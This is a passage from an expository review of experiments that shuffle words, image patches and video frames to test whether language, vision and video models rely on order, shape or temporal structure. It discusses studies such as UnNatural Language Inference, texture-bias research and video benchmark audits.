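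Sinha and colleagues studied natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They shuffled both sentences and described in advance three ways a model might respond:

- Model A treats shuffled sentences as meaningless and always answers "neutral".
- Model B tries to make sense of them, fails, and picks among the three labels evenly.
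- Model C ignores order and gives the same answer as for the original.

To tell these apart, they defined several measures of *permutation acceptance*, which is how readily a model assigns an item's correct label to shuffled versions of that item. The table compares the three hypothetical models with RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large inference dataset written by crowd workers. The hypothetical figures are calculated from the definitions, assuming that the three labels are equally common and that each model has RoBERTa-large's 90.6% accuracy on intact sentences.

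| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one correct permutation out of 100 | 33% | almost 100% | 91% | 98.7% |
| Items with more than a third of permutations correct | 33% | about 50% | 91% | 79.4% |
| Correct permutations, on items the model first got right | 33% | 33% | 100% | 70.7% |

The 98.7% figure is the best known from this study but the least informative, because a model that guesses has 100 chances per item, and the probability that it misses every time is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. The 70.7% figure is more informative because it shows that RoBERTa-large scored well above guessing but well below a model that ignores word order. RoBERTa-large was also confident in its correct answers on shuffled text, which a guessing model would not be.

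Together, the reported figures imply an average accuracy of about 67% on shuffled pairs. Chance is 33%, so RoBERTa-large lost roughly two fifths of its above-chance performance, which is a large loss for a model with a reputation for ignoring word order.

The same model did much worse on ANLI, a harder dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. In ANLI's first round, RoBERTa-large labeled 45.6% of the intact items correctly, and it gave the correct label to only 39% of the permutations of those items. Still, 90% of items had at least one permutation that it labeled correctly.

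Two experts in language inference labeled 200 shuffled pairs from MNLI to provide a human comparison. One got 58% right and the other 38%. Sinha and colleagues had chosen only permutations that RoBERTa-large had labeled correctly, so the model's score on this set was necessarily 100%. The results show that people struggle with pairs the model labeled correctly, but a random sample would have made the comparison fairer. The first expert's score also suggests that a careful reader can infer some labels from the words alone.

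In a last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of items with at least one permutation the model labeled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91%. So the model could learn to tell shuffled sentences from normal ones without losing accuracy on normal text, but ordinary fine-tuning had not trained it to do so.

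### Pretraining on shuffled text

A model pretrained on normal text may have learned about word order even if it makes little use of it in a given task. To prevent such learning in pretraining, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on normal text. The shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one with normal pretraining. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, the shuffled model scored 89.7% and the normal one 94.5%. The researchers concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together.

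Two of the paper's other results complicated this conclusion. When the models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, with another noun between the verb and its subject, the normally pretrained model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where chance is 50%. The shuffled model had therefore failed to learn some grammar, which its GLUE scores did not show. In addition, a model without position embeddings, which encode where each word stands, scored 57% on PAWS, far below the shuffled model. The size of this gap suggests that shuffling had left some useful information about word order.

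Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a model trained on shuffled text still retained some information about word order. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence from the model's internal representations of those words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 82% of the time for the model trained on normal text, 66% for the one trained on shuffled text and 50% for the one without position embeddings.

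They traced the leak to several sources. The earlier study shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords. If a model's vocabulary splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", those pieces stay together and in order wherever the word lands, so a model can learn from shuffled text that neighboring positions are related. Short sentences add to the leak because a random shuffle often leaves some words next to their original neighbors.

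Shuffling the subwords themselves removed much of this information but not all of it. Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that the rest came from sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences ("thank", for instance, often appears in "thank you"), so a model can partly infer from the words where a sentence ends. They tested this by training small models on randomly drawn words. The position embeddings showed a pattern only when short and long sentences drew on different pools of words.

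The choice of tasks was a separate problem. Ravishankar and colleagues tested the same pretrained models outside GLUE:

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC: questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| ReCoRD: reading comprehension | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
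| Winograd schemas: what does a pronoun refer to? | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande: a larger, filtered set of the same kind | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

One Winograd item reads "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Either man could be the one explaining, so only the word order shows who "he" is. On these items, models pretrained on shuffled text did no better than models without position embeddings, even though fine-tuning used normal text. ReCoRD and WinoGrande also exclude many items that a model could solve from word associations, which probably helps explain the large gaps. By contrast, *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) reports only slight differences between normal and shuffled models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA", which depend on word associations.

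The subword leak weakens the claim that a model can do without word order in pretraining, because the pretraining text kept some of that order. It matters little for the test-time experiments of Pham and colleagues or *UnNatural Language Inference*, whose models had learned from normal text. The problem with the tasks affects both the pretraining and the test-time studies.

### Recovering the order from the words

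Shuffling may also have done so little damage because the original order can usually be worked out from the words alone, so the information it carried isn't lost. Given "chased", "the", "the", "ball" and "dog", for example, most people would put the dog first.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tests how often a language model can recover the original order of shuffled words. The program starts from a random order, then repeatedly cuts the sentence in a few places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new order if GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rates it as more probable, and it stops when it finds no improvement. A separate test hid the order of seven consecutive words in a running text and scored all 5,040 possible orders. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time.

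They then gave three versions of the GLUE tests to BERT models that had learned the tasks from normal text:

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order recovered by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| RTE (accuracy) | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| QQP (accuracy) | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| CoLA (correlation with the correct labels) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

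Shuffling the words lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 18 points, so BERT did rely on word order. But the program restored most of the lost accuracy from the shuffled words alone, so most of what BERT needed could be recovered from them. The models in the earlier findings may therefore have answered shuffled items correctly either because they never used the order or because they partly restored it internally. BERT cannot have restored the order completely, because the program still improved its accuracy.

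A Wikipedia sentence said that an essay by Mao Zedong had furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. When the program tried to restore the sentence from its shuffled words, it returned a fluent sentence in which Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's thesis. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their pretraining study. They argued that a model that learns to unshuffle can learn only the most likely word order, whereas syntax concerns the actual order.

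In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to restore the word order of shuffled sentences. It succeeded 95% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing. On sentences like "Sam beats John", where either man could be the winner, it succeeded 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two orders.

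For real test items, they measured redundancy as the pointwise mutual information between a sentence *s* and its shuffled version *t*, log₂(*q*(*s*|*t*)/*p*(*s*)), where *p*(*s*) is the sentence's probability under a language model and *q*(*s*|*t*) is its probability under the restoring model, given the shuffled words. A high value means the original order can largely be inferred from the words. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer more often when this value was high, although the 95% interval for the overall effect just included zero (−0.09 to 3.67). The link was strong for COPA and almost absent for film reviews and paraphrases, where answers hardly changed whatever the value.

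COPA had looked insensitive to word order in the pretraining study by Ravishankar and colleagues. That result is compatible with the one from Chen and colleagues, because the models in the pretraining study read COPA items in normal order, while Chen and colleagues shuffled the words within the items.

This redundancy is common in ordinary language. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) argued that word meanings usually reveal who did what, and predicted that models trained on scrambled text would do well overall but fail where order is crucial, as in "man bit dog". Such sentences are also the right ones for testing explanations. Suppose a model reads "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", says that the mouse did the chasing, and explains that the mouse comes before the verb. Shuffling all the words leaves no correct answer, while swapping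 the two animals makes "cat" the correct answer. Because cats usually chase mice, the original sentence already shows whether the model follows word order when it conflicts with the model's expectations.

### Current language models

Today's large language models differ from BERT in two ways that affect shuffling tests. They usually answer from a prompt without fine-tuning on the task, so they have less opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks. But their training text may contain the test items, in which case they might recognize an item even after its words are shuffled.

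Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models. They report the percentage of above-chance performance that remains after the text is altered, calculated as 100 × (*s* − *c*)/(*s*₀ − *c*), where *s* is the score on altered text, *s*₀ the score on intact text and *c* the chance score. When the words were shuffled, four open-weight models kept between 32% and 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. That is less than the three fifths implied by the older RoBERTa-large results, although prompted and fine-tuned models are not strictly comparable. On ANLI, the four models kept at most 27%, and some scores fell to chance or below. As before, performance dropped most on the grammar task and least on film reviews.

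Much of the study used noun deletion instead of shuffling. The gap between the two inference datasets appeared here too, with every model that answered directly keeping 36% to 70% on MNLI and at most 29% on ANLI. A model four to five times larger, trained on the same data, was hardly more robust.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then asked why accuracy on MNLI stays so high when the text is altered. If models had memorized MNLI, they should do better on altered items whose text appeared in their training data. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was −0.8 points. Only seven had intervals that excluded zero, and those included differences in both directions. The other possible explanation was how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They often contradicted the premise by using a negation, and a word like "never" can signal a contradiction even when the words are shuffled or all the nouns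 are removed.

The researchers tested this on 368 new items based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. All eight models handled missing nouns better on items with MNLI's stylistic cues than on items without them. When the researchers deleted the function words, which carry the cues, the advantage reversed. These results make memorization an unlikely explanation for the models' robustness on MNLI and suggest that many BERT-era findings on the dataset partly reflected properties of its hypotheses.

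Damaged text also biases models toward a single answer. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them, up from 52%, and kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring label. With the correction, the model kept 49%. Without it, an experimenter can mistake a shift in the model's default answer for reliance on the removed words.

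Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, did not follow the pattern. Without nouns in the input, it kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MNLI. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, with no correction for answer bias.

### Can current models unscramble text?

A model that writes out its reasoning can put shuffled words back in order before it answers, so how to interpret an unchanged answer depends on how well the model can unscramble text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 restored text almost perfectly even when the letters in every word were fully scrambled, while older models did much worse. But the words stayed in order, which helped it considerably.

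Restoring word order is harder to score, because a scrambled sentence often has several valid orders. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression. Without a chain of thought, the models restored between 12% and 31%. People restored between 47% and 89%, depending on the script.

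The models often got the rough meaning of a scrambled expression even when they could not put it in order. They did far better on Chinese, whose characters carry meaning individually, than on Korean, whose characters mostly represent sounds (25% for simplified Chinese, 6% for Korean). Asking for a chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62% and GPT-4o's from 23% to 38%, but it added less than a point for two small models and lowered the score of a third. All of these models are at least a year old, and the strongest current ones may do better. Because reasoning can change scores this much, a shuffling experiment can give different results for the same model with reasoning on and off, so researchers should report which setting they used.

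The unshuffled part of a prompt can help a model repair the shuffled part. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gave models a disordered set of keywords followed by a normal question, and found signs that the models gradually inferred the arrangement of the keywords as they processed the question. Pham and colleagues had also left one text of each pair intact. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reported that models can extract answers even from a reasoning text with all its words shuffled.

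Models' internal representations depend on word order, even if their answers suggest otherwise. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models were given the intact sentence, 0.44 when one was given a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one was given the same words scrambled. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network.

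A model that detects word order may still make little use of it. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that the overall sentence representations of four models reflected who did what to whom more weakly than human judgments did. But some attention heads, which pass information between words, captured it reliably.

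## Shuffling the patches of an image

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the proposed explanation is that it recognized the dog's overall form, with the head, body and legs in the right places. To test this, an experimenter can cut the photograph into square tiles and put them back in a random order. The fur, eyes and nose are still in the picture, but they no longer form the outline of a dog. If the model needed that outline, its accuracy should fall on images shuffled this way.

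An image has no natural units comparable to words, so the experimenter has to choose the tile size. Experimenters usually try several grids, from coarse to fine. The table shows how each grid affects an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, in which a dog fills most of the frame.

| Grid | Tiles | Tile width | What survives inside a tile | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 112 pixels | Most of the head, or a pair of legs | How the largest parts fit together |
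| 3 × 3 | 9 | about 75 pixels | An eye and an ear, or a paw | The outline of the body |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | about 37 pixels | An eye, or the tip of the nose | The form of the head |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 28 pixels | Fur and short pieces of contour | Most recognizable parts |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 pixels | Fur and color | Nearly all shape |

Shuffling has two side effects that depend on the grid size. First, a random shuffle leaves an average of one tile in its original place, regardless of the number of tiles. With four tiles, that is a quarter of the image, and one shuffle in 24 changes nothing. Coarse grids therefore need several shuffles per image, or a rule that every tile must move. Second, every cut can create an artificial edge, and fine grids have more cuts. In a 224 × 224 image, the cuts in an *n* × *n* grid have a total length of 2(*n* − 1) × 224 pixels, which is 448 pixels for a 2 × 2 grid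 and 3,136 for an 8 × 8 grid. When accuracy collapses on a fine grid, the new edges may be partly responsible.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and combines their results layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, using position encodings to record where each patch was. The researchers shuffled patches within photographs from ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class collection for training and testing image classifiers.

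When the patches were shuffled, the transformers kept more of their accuracy than ResNet50, a convolutional network. A transformer without position encodings kept even more. Naseer and colleagues concluded that position encodings add little information about the structure of the image, and that the transformers do not use them to recover its global layout.

The comparison partly favored the transformers. They divided each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and their accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid matched it, because shuffling then left each patch intact. A convolutional network has no such grid, so its filters run across the edges that shuffling creates. Experimenters should therefore include shuffling grids that do not line up with the model's patches.

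The researchers also tested models trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer has replaced the original textures with random ones. Fur no longer indicates a dog in these images, so a model has to learn other cues. After this training, the transformers were no more tolerant of shuffling than a ResNet50 trained on the same images, which suggests that they relied more on shape. However, the transformers were also trained without the usual augmentations, which often include pasting a block of one image into another. Their lower tolerance may instead have come from seeing fewer images made of mismatched blocks.

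### Ignoring texture without using global shape

A model that ignores texture could recognize objects by a local detail that survives a change of texture, such as an eye, rather than by their overall form. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, built the Disrupted Structure Testbench to distinguish these possibilities.

For each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, the researchers made two versions with the same texture but a scrambled layout. A program started from random noise and adjusted it until its texture statistics matched the photograph's. Because this method doesn't cut up the photograph, the versions had no tile edges. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images, and the correct choice was always the original. A model's choice was the image whose final-layer vector was farthest from the other two. Guessing would be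 right a third of the time. Thirty-two people did the same task, seeing the images for 0.8 seconds.

| Who or what chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 93.7% |
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs | 69.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) trained to label photographs | 54.8% |
| ResNet50 trained only on stylized images | 52.6% |

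The ResNet50 trained on stylized images had scored highest on the usual test of preference for shape over texture, but here it did worse than an ordinary ResNet50. Maps of which pixels most affected a network trained with stylized images suggest why. In a picture of an owl, the network responded mainly to one eye, which looks much the same when the style is changed or the layout is scrambled.

Stylized images do not always reduce sensitivity to layout, despite the low score. When Wen and colleagues added them to ordinary training photographs, ResNet50 scored 73.3%, slightly better than without them. High scores also need careful interpretation. The same program made both scrambled images, so a model could find the original by detecting traces of the program in the other two. A model can also represent the layout without using it to label objects. The transformer that scored 93.7% had no component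 for labeling images.

### The dispute over texture bias

Much of this research responds to a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who made *cue-conflict* images by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the number of times it names the shape, divided by the number of times it names either the shape or the texture. People nearly always name the shape. Wen and colleagues measured ResNet50's shape bias at only 21%. Many researchers concluded from such results that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, and *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still presents this as an established finding.

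In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding of texture bias. They point out that the textures in cue-conflict images also contain color and pieces of contour, and that they cover the background as well as the object. The people in the original study chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. A more basic objection is that cue-conflict tests don't show which cue a model depends on, because it may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it would do just as well without it.

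They therefore weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They shuffled tiles on a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and on a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for 0.2 seconds. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

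| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer trained to label photographs | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

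The basic ResNet50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and almost three quarters under the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mostly on local shape, not texture. On the 6 × 6 shuffle, the basic ResNet50 kept a smaller share of its accuracy than people did, but modern training narrowed that gap by more than half with the same architecture.

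However, the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These measures are not strictly comparable, but a filter that removed more texture would probably have reduced accuracy more. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet50 had classified with great confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. So texture mattered more than the curated photographs suggested, although local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Accuracy depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebras, corn and spiders' webs, probably because their patterns are so distinctive.

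### Adding tile edges without moving tiles

To check how much of the damage came from artificial edges, Burgert and colleagues ran a grid-overlay control. They shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the tile borders, and pasted them onto the original image. The result has the edges of a shuffled image with every tile in its original place.

| Model | Grid | Accuracy kept with edges only | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
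|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 2 × 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 2 × 2 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| | 4 × 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| | 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 × 2 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | 4 × 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy more than the edges alone did in every case, so the edges do not explain the whole effect, but they can explain a lot of it. On the 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone made the basic ResNet50 lose 46% of its accuracy, about half of what it lost after shuffling.

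The control also reveals a difference between models that the shuffle alone hides. ConvNeXtV2 and the ResNet50 with modern training both kept about 34% of their original accuracy after an 8 × 8 shuffle, but the edges alone removed only 9% of ConvNeXtV2's accuracy and 45% of the ResNet50's. Moving the tiles therefore removed another 56 percentage points for ConvNeXtV2 and only 21 for the ResNet50, so ConvNeXtV2 seems to depend more on the arrangement of the tiles. These figures are rough, since the pasted strips also interrupt real contours and the effects of the edges and the moved tiles may not simply add up. Still, researchers who compare models on fine grids should run the control on each of them. Retraining the models on shuffled images would make the edges familiar, but it would also change the models under test.

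In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a convolutional network partly to imitate a model that used data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so emphasize contours. Compared with an ordinary convolutional network, it showed a stronger preference for shape on cue-conflict images, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffling grid became finer. The steeper fall is consistent with greater reliance on shape, but a network that depends more on edges may also be more easily misled by the artificial edges that shuffling creates between patches.

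### Rearranging the patches into a different object

A shuffled photograph of a dog still shows pieces of a dog, so "dog" remains a reasonable answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with images whose correct answer changes when the patches are rearranged. The researchers used an image generator to produce sets of 16 tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model passes only if it identifies both animals correctly, as with the pair accuracy used for reversed videos. The test had 72 pairs. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed on about 1% of them.

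Scores across 86 models ranged from near chance to close to human performance. ResNet50 got 17% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained to label photographs got 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, got 78%. This difference did not show in the two transformers' ImageNet accuracy, which was almost the same (76% and 75%).

The pairs would be a poor test if models could solve them by looking at the joins between tiles. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, convolutional networks that combine evidence from regions at most 33 pixels wide and cannot relate distant parts of an image. BagNets got between 1% and 6% of the pairs right, so the joins were not enough. The best BagNet still classified 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so small fragments are often enough to identify an object.

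To test what high scores depend on, the researchers also ran an experiment on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, in which each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. The score fell sharply, especially when they applied this limit in the middle layers. Blocking exchange between nearby patches instead had little effect. This is direct evidence that the model combined information from distant parts of the image.

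All the anagrams imitate black paint on a gray background, so texture helps little. The test therefore shows that a model *can* use the arrangement of parts, but not that it does so for photographs, where texture and local details are also available.

### Where the tests agree

These tests indicate that a preference for shape on cue-conflict images does not show that a model uses overall form. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on anagram scores, much as Wen and colleagues had found with scrambled layouts. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise because a model gets worse at recognizing texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model naming 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one naming 80% and 20%.

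Kim and colleagues therefore tested the cues separately, using white contours on a black background for shape and rearranged patches from inside the object for texture. ResNet50 recognized the two about equally well, giving a texture preference of about 0.5, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. This supports the view that such networks have no strong texture bias. Kim and colleagues also criticize the method Burgert and colleagues used, because it did not show the expected shift toward shape in models with shape-focused training. That criticism depends on the training working as intended, which the anagram and scrambled-layout results give reason to doubt.

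These findings are compatible if stylized images teach a model to use contours but not the arrangement of the whole object. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images raised ResNet50's score for contours from 0.56 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the correct label always ranks first. The model could have improved without using the whole arrangement, because an outline drawing still contains distinctive local pieces, such as the narrow neck of an hourglass.

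The evidence also supports the conclusion that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on local information. The basic ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid were rearranged, and a standard ResNet50 solved only a sixth of the anagrams. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the local information texture or local shape, and the answer depends partly on how each study defines and removes texture and shape.

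In several comparisons, training made a larger difference than architecture, so there is less support for a general claim that transformers use global shape and convolutional networks do not. ViT-B scored 54.8% or 93.7% on scrambled layouts, depending on how it was trained. Newer transformers do encode a good deal of information about shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used linear probes to separate objects from backgrounds in 25 such models. Most of the probes still worked well after the researchers replaced every texture at random, though probes for models trained to label objects tended to lose more accuracy. The probes do not show whether the models' labels depend on this shape information.

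A model that tolerates shuffling may still be able to use overall form. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, and they can recognize objects by their outlines. CLIP kept 95.9%, and related models trained on images and captions were among the best at anagrams. Photographs often contain enough local detail to identify an object without its overall form, which is another case of redundancy. If a model's explanation is that it recognized a dog by its outline, a correct answer after shuffling shows only that the intact outline was not necessary for that photograph. Anagrams are a stricter test of such explanations.

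## Shuffling and reversing the frames of a video

Unlike the patches of an image, the frames of a video are ordered in time, so an experimenter can reverse them as well as shuffle them. The two treatments test different things. If eight frames show a door swinging open, reversing them keeps each frame next to its original neighbors, so the door still moves smoothly but now closes. Shuffling them puts distant moments side by side, so the door might jump from half open to shut to wide open.

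How reversing or shuffling a video's frames affects the right answer depends on the question. If a video shows a door opening and the question is whether it opens or closes, reversal makes "closes" the right answer, and shuffling leaves no right answer. Reversal doesn't change how many times the door moves, but shuffling makes the original count invalid. Neither treatment changes the door's color. Reversal is the better test of a claim about direction, and shuffling suits claims that depend on continuous movement.

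Video models usually receive only a sample of the frames, often one per second, so the experimenter should shuffle the frames after sampling. Shuffling before sampling would give the model a different set of frames, which could by itself change its answers. If the model also receives a time stamp with each frame, the stamps should stay in sequence while the frames move. Otherwise a capable model could use the stamps to restore the original order.

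### Benchmarks on which shuffling changes little

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, shuffled the video frames in nine benchmarks and tested two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024. Both sizes lost the most accuracy on TVBench and TempCompass, two benchmarks designed to test the understanding of time, but still kept between 83% and 86% of their original accuracy there. On six others they kept at least 95%, and on LongVideoBench the smaller model did about 4% better with the frames shuffled.

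These percentages include answers that a model would have got right by guessing. On TVBench, the smaller model scored about 45% with ordered frames and 38% with shuffled ones, so it kept 84% of its accuracy. If guessing scores a third on that benchmark, the model kept only 38% of its above-chance accuracy, a large loss that is not visible in the uncorrected ratio. Correcting for guessing reveals no such loss on benchmarks where accuracy did not fall.

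An audit of seven benchmarks suggests why so many scores hold up. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted 32,396 questions according to how two models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered them:

- If both models were right without the video, the question counted as answerable from text.
- If both were right with ordered frames and stayed right after two separate shuffles, it counted as shuffle-proof.
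- If either model was right with ordered frames and wrong after shuffling, it counted as order-dependent.

The remaining questions include those that neither model could answer.

| Benchmark | Answerable from text | Shuffle-proof | Order-dependent | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 35% | 38% | 9% | 19% |
| EgoSchema | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| VideoMME | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| PerceptionTest | 19% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
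| LongVideoBench | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| MLVU | 29% | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| LVBench | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

About 73% of the questions in NExT-QA needed either no video or no particular frame order, so even a model that followed order perfectly would lose little accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

However, the labels are based on two models' answers, which may not reflect what the questions require. A question that depends on order but that both models got wrong falls into the remaining group. Some order-independent questions are also likely to be labeled order-dependent, because models change some answers for no good reason. Suppose each model loses a right answer on 5% of shuffled copies by accident, and one loss is enough for the label. With two models and two shuffles, about 19% of the order-independent questions that both models had answered correctly would then count as order-dependent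 (1 − 0.95⁴). Having people check the questions would give a more reliable estimate.

The order-dependent groups can also be too small to rank models. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B overall but scored lower on the order-dependent questions, 37.8% against 46.7%. Feng and colleagues interpret the lower score as a weaker grasp of time, but there were only 45 order-dependent questions, so the difference is four answers.

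### Models that never changed an answer

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid unsuitable questions in INFACT by testing order-sensitive items separately. Their *temporal sensitivity score* is the share of a model's correct answers that change after shuffling or reversal, so a model that repeats all of its correct answers scores zero.

The items fall into two groups. Some can be checked against the video alone, such as which action came first. Others also require knowledge of the world, such as whether a video shows the steps of a repair in a workable order. The table gives percentage scores for five of the 14 models.

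| Model | Video content: shuffled | Video content: reversed | World knowledge: shuffled | World knowledge: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-13B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 19% | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 28% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 49% | 74% | 70% |

Eight of the 14 models, all of them open, scored exactly zero on the world-knowledge items under both treatments. This is suspiciously low, because models change a few answers even when an edit should make no difference, and motion blur changed 30% of PLLaVA-13B's correct answers across all the world-knowledge questions. A likely explanation is that the order-sensitive items ask whether a procedure is "correct" or "incorrect", so a model that gives the same verdict on every video would repeat all its correct answers and score zero.

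Such a model is failing at the task, but its zero doesn't show whether it can detect frame order, and InternVL3.5-8B did change around a fifth of its answers on the video-content items. The researchers also made the "incorrect" videos by shuffling the steps of real procedures. If the order-sensitive set includes those videos, shuffling them again would usually leave "incorrect" as the right answer, and a model would score lower for keeping it.

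The comparison with items that do not depend on order, already described for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is more informative because it shows how often answers change by accident. Across the seven models that Yang and colleagues compared, the treatments changed between 14% and 28% of correct answers on order-sensitive items and between 4.5% and 9% on the others. The difference ranges from 8 percentage points for InternVL3-8B to 19 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These models respond to order, but they keep their original answer on most items that supposedly require it.

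### Tests on which shuffling removes almost everything

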